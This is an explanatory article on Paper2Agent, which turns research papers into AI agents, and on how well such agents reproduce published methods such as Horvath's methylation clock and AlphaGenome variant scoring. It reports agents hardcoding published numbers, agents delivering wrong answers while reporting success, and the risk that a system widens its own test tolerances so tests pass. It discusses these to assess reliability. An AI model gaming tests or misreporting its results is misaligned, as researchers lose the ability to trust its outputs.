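# Turning research papers into AI agents: how well they reproduce published methods, and the risks of using them on new data

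## What a paper agent is and what it means to reproduce a result

A paper agent is a language model connected to tools built from one research paper, so that a user can run the paper's method by asking in plain language. A typical request is "apply the method in this paper to my dataset." The best-known system for building such agents is Stanford's Paper2Agent. Miao, Davis and colleagues introduced it in *Interactive and Reliable AI Agents* (2025), which *Nature* published in September 2026.

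An example shows how much work that request takes without an agent. Horvath (2013), in *DNA methylation age of human tissues and cell types*, presented a way to estimate a person's age from DNA methylation, the chemical tags that cells attach to DNA and that change with age. Biologists call such methods methylation clocks. Horvath developed his on 8,000 samples from 82 datasets, covering 51 healthy tissues and cell types, and made the software free. The method multiplies the methylation reading at each of 353 sites by that site's weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to years with a calibration function. The estimates correlated with true age at 0.96, with a median error of 3.6 years, according to *Biological Aging Acceleration Due to Environmental Exposures*.

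Suppose a researcher wants to run the clock on her own blood samples. She has to find the software, check that it matches the paper, and install it along with any other packages it needs. Then she works out which sites the input file should contain, in what units and from which measuring device. She also chooses parameters, such as how to normalise the raw readings and what to put in place of missing ones. After running the software, she has to decide whether to believe the ages it produces. Newer methods require more setup. Miao and colleagues give the example of AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA. Before a biologist gets one prediction from it in code, she has to set up the environment, import several modules, create a client with an access key and build her inputs in the format the software requires.

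People have tried to shorten this list before. The publisher Elsevier ran an Executable Paper Grand Challenge to encourage articles that combined text with runnable code, and researchers later published Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text, code and output, alongside their articles. Readers could then rerun an analysis, but needed technical skill to do much with it. Papers with Code, a website that linked publications to public code repositories, made the code easier to find, but readers still had to install and run it. With all of these, readers also had to choose parameters for new data and judge the output themselves. Meanwhile, *The next unit of science* (Requarth, 2026) describes papers that now come with supplements longer than the manuscript, deposited datasets that other researchers rarely reuse, and code without documentation.

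### Agents, tools and servers

An agent is a language model that can use outside programs as well as produce text. It works in a loop, taking a step, reading the result and then choosing the next step.

A tool is a function with a fixed set of inputs and outputs that the model can call instead of writing new code. Its purpose is to leave the model fewer decisions. Without tools, a model asked to estimate ages from methylation data may write a new script each time, making slightly different choices. With a tool, the same code runs every time, and the model only picks the tool and fills in its inputs. Miao and colleagues present this as a defence against "code hallucination", inaccurate model-written code that leads to wrong scientific results. The defence is partial, since a model can still fill in the inputs wrongly.

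The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between models and tools from different makers. An MCP server is a program that offers functions and files to any model application that supports the protocol. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists three things a server can provide. Tools are functions that the model can execute. Resources are data or documents that give the model context. Prompts are templates that guide the model through a task. According to the Model Context Protocol's *server concepts* page, the model decides when to call a tool, the application decides which resources to load, and the user decides when to use a prompt.

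A server for Horvath's clock might offer one tool that takes a table of methylation readings and returns an estimated age for each sample. Its resources could include the 2013 article, the 353 weights and a small example dataset. A prompt could list the steps in order: check which device produced the readings, normalise them, run the clock, and plot estimated age against known age. A tool's definition also states the type of each input. In the documentation's example, a flight search takes two cities as text and a travel date in date format, so the software can reject a word entered as the date. But checking input types would not catch a correctly formatted table of readings from people on whom the clock works badly.

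### Reproducing a result and using the method elsewhere

Under the standard definition, in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), reproducing a result means obtaining consistent results from the same input data, code and conditions of analysis. For the clock, that means running Horvath's software on his samples and getting the same ages he did. In many cases the National Academies expect "near bitwise agreement", meaning practically the same digits.

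This depends on the released artifacts, meaning any code, data or trained model weights published with the text. If the software had disappeared, a programmer could still rewrite the clock from the article's description and run it on the original samples. This is called reimplementation, and it tests whether the description is good enough to work from. Replication tests the paper's claim on new data, which here means recruiting other people, measuring their methylation and checking whether estimated age still follows real age.

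The literature uses these terms inconsistently. In *Artifact Review and Badging*, ACM, the main professional society for computing, uses "replicability" for getting the same result with independently developed artifacts, which is close to reimplementation. ACM announced in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) that it was swapping its definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" to match other fields, so a "replicated" badge from before the change means what a "reproduced" badge means after it. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rerunning the original code from rebuilding the analysis from the paper's text, and adds a further test, on the same data, of whether the result survives other reasonable analytical choices. A developer's claim that an agent "replicated" a paper can therefore be hard to interpret without knowing whose code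 and data the agent used.

An agent's answer to the researcher's request can be judged on its fidelity and on its validity for new data. Fidelity is how closely what the agent runs matches what the authors ran. Validity is whether the method's assumptions hold for the user's new data. A reproduction is evidence of fidelity but doesn't settle validity, and the clock's later history shows how much the two can differ.

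In *Male-specific age estimation based on Y-chromosomal DNA methylation*, researchers ran the publicly available clock on 127 male samples and found a typical error of 5.06 years, compared with the 3.7 years Horvath had reported for whole blood. For men over 60, the error was 5.73 years. *Methylation clocks fail to generalize across genetically admixed individuals* reports a correlation of 0.72 between estimated and real age in a White cohort, which is below Horvath's figure but in line with earlier studies of older people. It also reports lower accuracy in cohorts with substantial African ancestry. Horvath's 353 sites are all present on the 450K, an older measuring array, but *Technical variability across the 450K, EPICv1, and EPICv2 DNA methylation arrays* lists 19 of them as missing from the newer EPICv1 and 13 as missing from EPICv2, which came after it. The user or the agent has to substitute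 something for the missing sites.

A paper agent that exactly reproduced all of Horvath's published ages would have made the same errors on these samples. The researchers could detect the errors only because they knew the people's actual ages. Most users of a method don't know the correct values and are usually using the method to estimate them.

### Errors in runs that finish normally

A silent error is a wrong result from a run that finishes normally and looks plausible. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, give the example of the time step in a simulation of moving atoms. Suppose the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent sets 1 femtosecond, the run is slower but the physics is still correct. At 10 femtoseconds, the simulation crashes immediately, so the error is obvious. At 3 femtoseconds,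 it finishes and produces believable data in which the thermodynamics is wrong. Park and colleagues say that only reading the simulation script will catch this kind of error.

Some evidence on how common this is comes from *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which examined 580 runs in which a data-analysis agent called DS-STAR had scored zero. In 405 of them, about 70%, the agent had delivered a normal-looking wrong answer and reported no failure, even though DS-STAR checks its own work repeatedly. Those 405 runs are 38% of the full set of 1,054 tasks. The tasks were general data analysis, and the model behind the agent was not among the strongest of 2026, so the rate for a good paper agent could be much lower. But this type of failure also occurs in scientific work. In *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), agents without the relevant background material failed at astrophysics tasks mostly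 by writing valid code that computed the wrong thing. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives an example from tool calls, in which a database returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and the agent reports on them as if they were the full set.

Published papers can also contain errors that their authors missed. In an erratum to his 2013 article, Horvath (2015) reported that he had used the wrong calibration function for the cancer tissue samples, which added an offset to their ages. He withdrew the statement that most types of cancer are associated with an increased methylation age, but the results for healthy tissue still held. An agent that reran the original cancer analysis in 2014 would have reproduced the published numbers exactly and reached the same false conclusion. An agent that used the correct function would have disagreed with the paper, and a benchmark would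 have marked it down. The risk remains when an agent implements a model from a published description, because it tends to carry over the description's mistakes, according to *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026).

A result is often hard to reproduce because the paper is underspecified, meaning it leaves open a choice that changes the result. Biologists who measure gene activity cell by cell mostly analyse the data with one of two software packages, Seurat or Scanpy, and a methods section may just refer to the standard workflow. In *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, Rich, Moses and colleagues (2024) ran both packages on the same data with default settings. The two lists of marker genes, the genes that distinguish one group of cells from another, had an overlap of 0.62 (genes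 on both lists divided by genes on either), and Seurat's list was about 50% longer. When they gave Scanpy the same settings and the same groups of cells as Seurat, the overlap rose to 0.99. Both packages worked, but their defaults differed, so a paper that doesn't record them has not fully described its method.

Such gaps are common. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), eleven of thirteen astrophysics papers from *Nature* had at least one issue that left it unclear how to reach the result. For machine learning, *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) uses 8,921 requirements that experts had identified for reproducing 23 papers. The median paper's text fully specified 45.3% of its requirements. In social science, Kohler and colleagues traced most of their agents' wrong estimates to underspecified methods and fewer to the agents' own mistakes.

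If a paper describes its method loosely, exact agreement is too much to expect, so testers set a tolerance for how far a reproduced number may be from the published one and still count as a match. At computer-security conferences, the review rules on secartifacts call for the main results "within an allowed tolerance". The choice of tolerance can decide whether a result counts as reproduced. Kohler and colleagues grade the percentage gap, from A for a number within 2% of the original to E for a gap of 60% or more. They also check whether a coefficient lies within 1.96 of the original standard errors, roughly the margin of statistical uncertainty around the published estimate. If the published coefficient is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.20, a reproduced value of 0.85 passes the second test, which allows a difference of 0.39, but gets an E on the first because it is 70% too high. If the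 standard error is 0.004 instead, a reproduced value of 0.509 gets an A but fails the second test because it is more than two standard errors off.

A number can also match the published one because the agent copied it. In early versions of their set-up, Kohler and colleagues let the models see the published results, and the agents often copied them. The instructions to the reproducing agents in *Scientist World* (2026) require them to implement the original paper's actual method but not to match its exact numbers, and they count hardcoding published values as fabrication.

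Catching that requires provenance, the record that traces a reported number to the code, data and run that produced it. RADAR, a system built by Yan and colleagues, records the inputs, settings and outputs of each operation and checks new operations against that record; silent errors fell from 405 to 289. A cruder check is a clean replay, in which a tester reruns the submitted workflow from scratch and judges only what the rerun produces. In 2019 the National Academies noted that human researchers make many decisions about data selection and parameters during a study, and that most scientists didn't use the tools that could record them.

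Provenance would have shown which calibration function Horvath applied to the cancer samples, but somebody still had to notice that it was the wrong one. A researcher using a paper agent therefore needs to check both whether the agent ran the published method and whether its answer on the new data is right. She can approach the first question by comparing outputs with the paper and reading the record of the run. For the second, she needs to know her own data or find samples for which she already has the answer.

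## Paper2Agent: building tested tools from a paper and its code

Paper2Agent automates part of the work of checking that a tool reproduces the published method. It builds tools from the authors' worked examples, runs each tool on those examples, and keeps it only if the results match those in the examples. Miao and colleagues first demonstrated the system on three pieces of biology software, AlphaGenome, TISSUE and Scanpy, and tested the AlphaGenome agent most closely.

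AlphaGenome is a Google DeepMind model that reads about a million letters of DNA and predicts, for a given type of cell, which parts the cell copies into RNA, where the chromatin (the packaging around the DNA) is open, how the cell splices the RNA and how the DNA folds. According to JBrowse's *AlphaGenome predictions*, the model outputs most of its predictions as the signals that standard laboratory experiments would produce. Biologists often use it to study variants, places where one person's DNA differs from another's. To score a variant, the model makes one prediction with the mutation and one without, and summarises the difference. This takes one second, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The score is a prediction, so a biologist needs an experiment to confirm it.

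AlphaGenome users normally reach the model through Google's servers, so the AlphaGenome agent's tools contain no copy of it and instead send requests to Google with the user's access key. If Google changed the model, the agent's answers could change even if its own code stayed the same. According to Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, the service is free for non-commercial use and suits analyses that need thousands of predictions, but probably not more than a million.

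### From repository to server

Miao and colleagues built Paper2Agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An orchestrator agent directs four sub-agents: an environment manager, a tutorial scanner, a tool extractor and a test verifier. A user starts the process with one command that gives the address of the paper's code repository and a name for the project folder.

The conversion has six steps. The system first finds and downloads the official repository, along with any supplementary data and configuration files. The environment manager then sets up a separate workspace, installs the packages the code needs at fixed versions, and checks that the code loads. Next, the tutorial scanner searches the repository for tutorials, the worked examples that teach people to use the software, and lists the ones worth using.

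In the fourth step, the system runs the chosen tutorials from start to finish on their example data and records the inputs, outputs, figures, running conditions and any unstated assumptions. The tool extractor then rewrites the tutorials' code as separate functions with defined inputs and outputs, and the test verifier tests them. Finally, the system combines the tools, resources and prompts in one MCP server.

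The tutorials matter more to the result than the article does. They are short and usually run, and the system can check its work against their saved outputs. But they teach people to use the software, and may not contain the analyses behind the paper's main claims. Google DeepMind's introductory AlphaGenome tutorial, *Quick start*, became six tools. These predict signals for a DNA sequence, a region of the human genome and a mouse sequence; show and score the effect of a variant; and change the letters in a sequence to see which ones matter. None of them retrains AlphaGenome or repeats the comparisons with rival models behind DeepMind's claim to the best performance. A biologist can score a variant without those comparisons, but they are needed to check whether AlphaGenome is as good as its paper claims.

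In the instructions published with the *Paper2Agent* code (2025), Miao and colleagues estimate that a conversion takes from 30 minutes to more than three hours. They estimate a one-time cost of about $15 for a complex repository such as AlphaGenome's, using Claude Sonnet 4. The output folder holds the server, the copied repository, the executed tutorials, the test code and the test logs, so a user can trace a tool back to its tutorial and see how it was tested.

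Paper2Agent gives an existing AI model a set of functions, documents and instructions. It doesn't train the model, although some press coverage has described its agents as trained on their papers. On the demo page, the developers recommend connecting the finished server to an existing coding agent, such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI. Because the underlying model is unchanged, it is as likely as before to misread a request or over-interpret a result, but the user can switch to a better model without converting the paper again. *Reimagining research papers as interactive and reliable AI agents* (Downes, 2026) describes the September 2026 release of Paper2Agent itself as an "AI skill", meaning a package of instructions that a coding agent can load.

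### How a tutorial cell becomes a tool

Google DeepMind's notebook *Scoring and visualizing a single variant* scores the variant in one code cell, producing a table of 38,357 rows that covers many kinds of signal in many biological cell types. The next code cell, headed "Visualize variant effects", plots the predictions with and without the mutation for comparison.

The settings at the top of that code cell are a list of three codes for the cell types to show, followed by switches for what to draw. The switches are on for RNA-seq, which measures how much RNA a cell makes from each gene, and CAGE, which measures where the copying of DNA into RNA starts. They are off for ATAC and DNase, two measurements of open chromatin. A biologist who wants a different figure edits these values by hand and runs the code cell again.

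The tool extractor turned the cell into a function called "visualize_variant_effects". Its inputs include the variant's chromosome, its position, the usual letter at that position and the letter that replaces it. The user or the model can also set the species, the length of DNA to read, the cell types and each drawing switch. Every input has a type and a short description, which the model uses to fill in the inputs. The function saves its figure to a file and returns a summary of its output.

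Each input also has a default value taken from the tutorial. The default variant is a change from A to C at position 36,201,698 on chromosome 22. Google DeepMind's *Visualizing predictions* uses the same variant as an example because researchers already know that it reduces the activity of the APOL4 gene and alters its splicing.

Defaults are convenient, but they remove a safeguard. A function without a default stops with an error if the model omits an input, whereas this one runs with the tutorial's value. The model is unlikely to omit the variant, since the user's question is about it. It could more easily omit the cell types, and then the figure would show the tutorial's three cell lines whatever tissue the user cared about. Anyone who read the figure's labels would see this.

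Choosing the cell type takes some judgment, even when the model remembers to supply one. One of the tutorial's three cell-type codes stands for HepG2, a line of cells grown from a liver tumour. If a user asks what a variant does "in the liver", the model could choose HepG2 or healthy liver tissue. Both would run and give believable figures, but the figures could disagree. The tool fixes the program code that runs, but the model still has to choose the cell type.

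### What a passed test proves

The test verifier writes tests for each extracted function, runs them, looks for the cause of any failure, applies a fix and tries again. The tests use only the tutorial's examples and compare the resulting numbers and figures with the tutorial's. If a function keeps failing, the system removes the line of code that registers it with the server, so the model can't call it.

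Two Russian press accounts describe the version that *Nature* published in September 2026: Antipov's *PDF больше недостаточно. Учёные превращают статьи в работающих ИИ-агентов* (2026) and iXBT's *Научные статьи превратили в ИИ-агентов, которые сами выполняют описанные в них исследования*. Both describe the same rule of dropping tools that fail. iXBT adds that each remaining tool keeps a link to the original source code, which gives users some of the provenance they need to check a result.

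A passed test shows that the tool returns the tutorial's outputs when given the tutorial's inputs. This rules out many conversion errors, such as a missing package, an incompatible version, an incorrectly copied formula or a function that the model made up. An agent that writes a new script for every request has no such check.

The test provides little evidence that the tool works on other inputs, which is what it was built to do. For example, the extractor might make the cell type an input of the function but leave the tutorial's three cell lines hard-coded in a later line. The test would still pass because it uses the same cell lines, but a user who asked about the brain would get a figure for the wrong cells. The test verifier can't easily avoid this, since the tutorial's inputs are usually the only ones for which it has a reference answer. A tester could catch some of these mistakes without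 a reference answer by changing the cell type and checking that the output changes too.

Another weakness is that the same system, running on one model, writes the tool, writes the test and repairs whatever fails. If a reproduced number is slightly off, the system can fix the function or widen the test's tolerance, and either change will make the test pass. Miao and colleagues keep the tests and logs so that people can check which it did, but this protects only users who read them.

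A tutorial can also contain an error, as Horvath's cancer analysis did. The test verifier would then use the wrong numbers as its reference, and it would change a correct tool to match them or drop the tool.

### The AlphaGenome benchmark

In the 2025 preprint, Miao and colleagues asked the AlphaGenome agent 30 questions. They based 15 on the tutorials and wrote 15 new ones to test whether the agent could go beyond the tutorials. Each question had a specific answer, such as a number or a gene name. The researchers wrote and ran code themselves to find the correct answers, and they graded the agents' replies by hand.

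They compared the paper agent with Claude Code, which had a copy of the AlphaGenome repository but no tools built from it, and with Biomni, a general biomedical agent from a Stanford-led team. Ling (2026), in *Meet Biomni*, describes Biomni as able to turn a plain-language request into a whole research workflow. All three agents ran on the May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Agent | Tutorial questions correct (of 15) | New questions correct (of 15) |
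|---|---|---|
| Paper agent | 15 | 15 |
| Claude Code with the repository | 9 | 12 |
| Biomni | 6 | 9 |

The paper agent was also faster, with a median speed-up of more than 1.7 times over the other two.

The tutorial questions are weaker evidence, because Paper2Agent had already tested its tools on the tutorials' examples and dropped any that failed. A high score on them mostly shows that the model can pick the right tool and give it the right inputs. The new questions are a better test, but they don't seem to have been harder, since Claude Code and Biomni each answered three more of them correctly than they did tutorial questions.

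The agents also started with different resources. The paper agent started with the software installed and the code written during the conversion. Claude Code had a local copy of the repository and was told to write and run its own code without taking answers from the notebooks. Biomni received only the repository's web address and the access key, so its lower score may partly reflect the extra work of finding and installing the software.

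A perfect score on 15 questions leaves considerable uncertainty about an agent's accuracy. If the questions are independent, an agent that is right 90% of the time would answer all 15 correctly in about one attempt out of five, and an agent that is right 80% of the time would do so in about one out of 28. The exact 95% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy has a lower end of about 78%, the accuracy at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 2.5%. The result is therefore compatible with an agent that gets one new question in five wrong. Pooling all 30 questions raises the lower end to about 88%, but half of those questions are the easier kind for this agent.

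The comparison with Claude Code on new questions is also uncertain. The two agents differed on three of these questions, and the paper agent was right on all three. If the agents were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same agent a quarter of the time. The evidence is much stronger over all 30 questions, where the agents differed on nine and the paper agent was right on all nine. Equally good agents would produce such a one-sided result about once in 256 tries. The tools did help Sonnet 4, but 30 questions aren't enough to measure by how much.

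These calculations assume that the 15 questions are a fair sample of what users would ask. Miao and colleagues wrote them with AlphaGenome's functions in mind, and each has one correct answer. The example query in their published instructions is more ambitious, asking for the gene through which a variant causes an unusually low level of a type of cholesterol and specifying heart data. AlphaGenome can rank genes by the predicted effect of the variant on them, but a high rank doesn't prove that a gene is responsible for the low cholesterol level.

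In the September 2026 version, according to iXBT, the agent scored 98.7% on the 15 tutorial tasks and 100% on the 15 new ones. A single run of 15 questions can't produce a score of 98.7%, so the figure is probably an average over repeated runs, such as 74 correct answers out of 75. Repeated runs would show that the agent answers consistently, but they add no new questions, so they barely reduce the uncertainty about how it would do on others.

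### Agreement with human analysts

For TISSUE and Scanpy, Miao and colleagues compared the agents' results with those of people who ran the same software on the same data.

TISSUE is a method for spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at known positions in a slice of tissue. Many spatial techniques cover only some of the genes. Researchers can predict the missing ones from single-cell data, which covers more genes but doesn't record where each cell was. TISSUE estimates the uncertainty of each prediction and gives an interval around it. James Zou worked on both TISSUE and Paper2Agent, so the people testing Paper2Agent were familiar with the software.

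The researchers gave the TISSUE agent three files, containing the spatial measurements, the positions and the single-cell data, and asked for the prediction interval for the gene Acta2. The agent loaded and prepared the data, predicted the gene's activity and calculated the interval without further help. Its output matched the results people got by following the TISSUE tutorial by hand on the same mouse brain data. Paper2Agent had also turned the paper's data availability section into a list of datasets that the agent could search and download, for instance to fetch only the mouse data.

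The match shows that the agent ran TISSUE as a careful person would, but not that the intervals are right. A 95% prediction interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time, and whether it does depends on the tissue and on how well the single-cell data fits it. Users can check this on their own data by hiding some genes they have measured, having the agent predict them, and counting how often the measured values fall inside the intervals.

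Scanpy, one of the two single-cell packages that Rich and colleagues compared, is much larger than a typical paper's code. Miao and colleagues converted only the part that most users need first, which cleans the data and sorts the cells into groups. The conversion produced seven tools in about 45 minutes, and iXBT gives the cost as $13. A user has to remove poor-quality cells, normalise the counts, choose the informative genes, simplify the data and group the cells, in that order, before labelling the groups by cell type. Paper2Agent wrote this sequence into an MCP prompt, so a user can request the standard analysis by giving only the path to her file.

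In the preprint's test, the agent's results matched those of human researchers on three public blood-cell datasets not included in Scanpy's code. The researchers had followed Scanpy's official tutorials, as had Paper2Agent when it built the prompt, so the results were likely to agree as long as the agent ran the steps correctly. Someone using Seurat with its default settings could have reached a noticeably different list of marker genes, as Rich and colleagues found, and neither list would have been wrong. The three datasets are also similar, since each contains roughly a thousand blood cells and comes from the same supplier, 10x Genomics.

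The Scanpy prompt tells the model to inspect the data first and change the default settings only where they would give incorrect results. This is sensible advice, but it requires the model to judge whether the method's assumptions hold for the new data, and the tests on the tutorial's examples don't check that judgment. iXBT reports that in the September 2026 version the agent matched researchers on four public datasets when both used the same settings, and adapted its settings to the data on seven others. The first result is evidence that the agent reproduces the method faithfully, but the second is harder to interpret because changing the settings can be a good or bad decision.

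### Converting a hundred papers

AlphaGenome, TISSUE and Scanpy come with good tutorials, but most papers' code is less tidy. The September 2026 version of Paper2Agent includes a larger trial on 100 computational biology papers, and according to Antipov, the system produced a full agent for 74 of them. iXBT reports that it created 599 candidate tools in this trial and that 593 passed validation, or about eight for each converted paper.

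The 74% success rate is for papers, while the 99% rate is for candidate tools. A tool becomes a candidate only after the system has found the code, made it run and located something to extract. Most failures probably happen before that point, so the 99% rate is little help in predicting whether the system will succeed on a new paper. That rate also includes tools that passed after repairs.

Antipov also describes tests on ten papers outside biology, in AI, statistics, econometrics, game theory and astrophysics, where the agents averaged 98.1% accuracy on 42 tasks. Adding these papers to the 100 gives 84 agents from 110 papers, or 76%. If each of the ten had had the same 74% chance of converting as the biology papers, all ten would have converted only about one time in 20. They were probably better suited to conversion than the average paper, so they are weak evidence of how well Paper2Agent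 would work on astrophysics or econometrics in general.

According to both press accounts, converting AlphaGenome into 22 tools took 45 minutes on an ordinary personal computer and cost about $14. Users still pay for the model each time they ask the agent a question, and for any computing the method needs.

The trial also included 300 questions based on the papers' tutorials. Antipov reports that Paper2Agent with Sonnet 4 answered 91.2% correctly, compared with 80.3% for the same model with direct access to the paper and its repository. A newer model, Sonnet 4.6, closed more than half of that gap, answering 86.3% correctly with the same direct access and no prepared tools. Stronger models have appeared since, and some may do as well with a repository as Sonnet 4 did with tools. Prepared tools would still have the advantage that people can inspect their code before relying on it.

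The error rate on tutorial questions was almost 9%, even though the tools had passed tests based on the same kind of material. The errors must therefore have come mainly from later stages, when the model chose a tool, filled in its inputs or read its output, or from questions that the tools didn't cover. Antipov reports the authors' warning that these tests mainly measure whether an agent can correctly rerun existing calculations.

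For papers without usable code, Paper2Agent builds a more limited agent that answers questions from a searchable collection of the text, tables, figures and supplements. Antipov reports 89% correct answers on 100 tasks of this type. Such an agent can help a reader find a fact in a long supplement, but it can't run the method on new data.

### Is a failed conversion a test of the paper?

Miao and colleagues argue that failures are informative because how easily a paper becomes an agent can serve as a practical measure of its reproducibility and rigour. The 2026 trial gives this some support. Antipov attributes its failures to missing or broken code, missing data and models, dependency problems, and scripts that the system couldn't adapt to other inputs. Missing code or data would stop a human reader too, and a converter can find such gaps in an hour for a few dollars. An author could run one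 before submitting a paper and fix what it found.

However, a paper may come with a single script that reproduces every published number exactly from one dataset. That paper is fully reproducible under the National Academies' definition, but Paper2Agent may fail to convert it because the script doesn't work on other data. Many papers report a finding about a particular dataset and don't offer a method for others to use, so whether Paper2Agent can convert them is not a reasonable test of their reproducibility.

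An easy conversion also doesn't show that a paper's claims are right. Paper2Agent converted AlphaGenome into 22 tools without anyone repeating the training or evaluation in the AlphaGenome paper. Conversion tests whether the software is usable, and researchers can write excellent software for a method that performs worse than their paper claims.

The measure also depends on the model doing the conversion. A stronger model may fix a dependency problem that a weaker one could not, which would raise the paper's score even though nothing in the paper or its code had changed. A single failure could also come from a time limit, an access key or an unusual programming language. The log of a failed conversion is more useful than the pass-or-fail result because it shows whether a file was missing or the converter stopped early. This would matter a good deal if journals adopted the "agent availability"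 section that, as Downes notes, the authors expect to see in future papers.

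## Paper agents on new questions: three genetic analyses

The AlphaGenome agent scored close to 100% on its benchmark, but Miao and colleagues could check every answer by running the code themselves. They also gave their agents three questions that running code can't answer, about why particular genetic variants are associated with cholesterol levels or with the risk of ADHD and psoriasis. On such questions, an agent can still name the wrong gene even if it runs every tool correctly.

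All three questions start from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), in which researchers read the DNA of many people and look for variants that are more common in those with a disease or a high level of something such as cholesterol. The study identifies a stretch of DNA, or locus, but usually can't pinpoint the responsible variant, because people inherit neighbouring variants together and a dozen of them may show almost the same association. It can't identify the affected gene either. Most GWAS variants lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes and probably act by changing how active a nearby gene is, and there may be several genes nearby.

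### LDL cholesterol: SORT1 or its neighbours

Miao and colleagues asked the AlphaGenome agent why a change from G to T at position 109,274,968 on chromosome 1 is associated with LDL cholesterol, the kind that contributes to heart disease. The example comes from *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026). The agent planned its own analysis, scored the variant for many kinds of signal, kept the tissues relevant to cholesterol, drew figures and wrote a report that named SORT1 as the gene most likely to be responsible. According to Miao and colleagues, the AlphaGenome paper had emphasised two neighbouring genes, CELSR2 and PSRC1.

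The agent gave two reasons. The first was that the variant's predicted effect on SORT1 in the liver had a quantile score of 0.99982, meaning that about 18 in 100,000 variants would have a stronger predicted effect. The second was that SORT1 encodes sortilin, a protein involved in the secretion of LDL and its precursor, VLDL.

Miao and colleagues then looked the variant up by hand in GTEx, a project that measures gene activity in human tissues and relates it to the donors' DNA. They reported these figures for the three genes:

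| Gene | AlphaGenome quantile score | GTEx p-value in liver |
|---|---|---|
| SORT1 | 0.99982 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| CELSR2 | 0.99998 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| PSRC1 | 0.99998 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁵⁰ |

The AlphaGenome scores are slightly higher for the other two genes, where only about 2 in 100,000 variants rank above this one, so the agent's first reason doesn't favour SORT1. The GTEx p-values are so small that the variant is almost certainly associated with the activity of all three genes. SORT1 has the smallest, so its association is the clearest, but this could reflect a larger effect or a less noisy measurement. Neither column measures whether changing a gene's activity changes cholesterol. Only the agent's second reason, which came from the biological literature, distinguishes SORT1 from its neighbours.

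More data of the same type wouldn't help much to show which gene lowers LDL cholesterol. *Mendelian randomization while jointly modeling cis genetics identifies causal relationships* uses inherited variants as natural experiments to estimate how a gene's activity affects a trait. With GTEx liver data, it gives nearly the same result for all three genes. More activity goes with lower LDL, by 0.087 mg/dl per standard deviation for SORT1, 0.085 for PSRC1 and 0.099 for CELSR2. The three estimates use overlapping variants. If one variant raises the activity of all three genes, all three will seem to lower cholesterol, even if only one does.

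Geneticists are fairly sure that the variant responsible is rs12740374. *Evaluation of the Metabochip Genotyping Array in African Americans* also found that it had the strongest association with LDL in the region, at about 6.5 mg/dl per copy. That agreement is useful because people of African descent tend to inherit shorter blocks of DNA together, which makes neighbouring variants easier to tell apart. According to *Genomic and Precision Medicine Approaches in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease*, the change to T creates a site where the protein C/EBPα can attach and alter the activity of SORT1.

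To identify the gene, researchers need evidence about one gene at a time. *Mapping Novel Pathways in Cardiovascular Disease Using eQTL Data* describes a 2010 study in which Musunuru and colleagues measured gene activity in 62 human livers. People with two copies of the less common version of a nearby variant had more than 12 times as much SORT1 activity as people with none. The researchers then raised and lowered SORT1 activity in the livers of live animals, which changed the animals' LDL, and they ruled out CELSR2 and PSRC1 as causes.

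More recently, Mitok, Schueler and colleagues (2023), in *Missense variants in SORT1 are associated with LDL-C in an Amish population*, looked for variants that change the sortilin protein. Among about 6,000 Amish adults, 35 carried one such variant and had LDL about 22 mg/dl higher than expected. Another 304 carried a different variant and had LDL about 8 mg/dl lower than expected. The evidence for the second variant is weaker, because people often inherit it together with rs12740374 and its effect shrank when the researchers analysed the variants jointly. The first variant's effect held up in the joint analysis, but the estimate is based on only 35 carriers and its confidence interval runs from 8 to 36 mg/dl.

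The evidence from mice is mixed. When Mitok and colleagues put the first variant into mice, cholesterol fell. *Sortilin restricts secretion of apolipoprotein B-100 by hepatocytes* (Conlon, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial explanation for such conflicting results. Mice without the gene secreted normal amounts of apoB-100, the main protein in LDL, on an ordinary diet, but more than normal on a high-fat diet. Mitok and colleagues note that earlier contradictory results in mice and cells had raised the possibility that a different gene was responsible, but they take their own findings in people as support for SORT1.

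The agent probably named the right gene. But geneticists had identified SORT1 as the likely gene by 2010, and the underlying language model's training data very likely included that finding. To support the point about sortilin, Miao and colleagues cite a 2015 review whose title calls SORT1 a "cardiovascular risk gene". Hiding the gene names would be one way to test how much of the agent's answer came from its analysis and how much from training data. Based on the scores alone, it should have preferred CELSR2 or PSRC1.

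Miao and colleagues see the agent's disagreement with the AlphaGenome paper as a strength, because a user can re-evaluate a published conclusion with a single prompt, using "independent model-based evidence". But the agent used the same AlphaGenome model as the original paper, so its evidence isn't independent. Miao and colleagues also propose revisiting conclusions this way across many studies. The value of doing so depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees with a paper.

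Suppose that 1,000 papers each name a gene and 900 are correct, and that an agent names the right gene 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the papers' mistakes. The agent will correct 90 of the 100 wrong papers and contradict 90 of the 900 correct ones, so when it disagrees with a paper, it is right only about half the time. It would be right more often than that only if it were more reliable than the papers, which nobody can know without testing it at loci where experiments have already identified the gene, ideally after the model's training ended. According to Antipov, the authors say in the September 2026 version that the disagreement doesn't automatically make the original conclusion wrong, which is the safer reading.

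### ADHD: one variant from 209 candidates

In the second analysis, Miao and colleagues combined the AlphaGenome agent with a recent GWAS of ADHD. Paper2Agent turned the study's published statistics and supplementary tables into MCP resources, and the researchers connected Claude Code to both servers. They call the result an "AI co-scientist".

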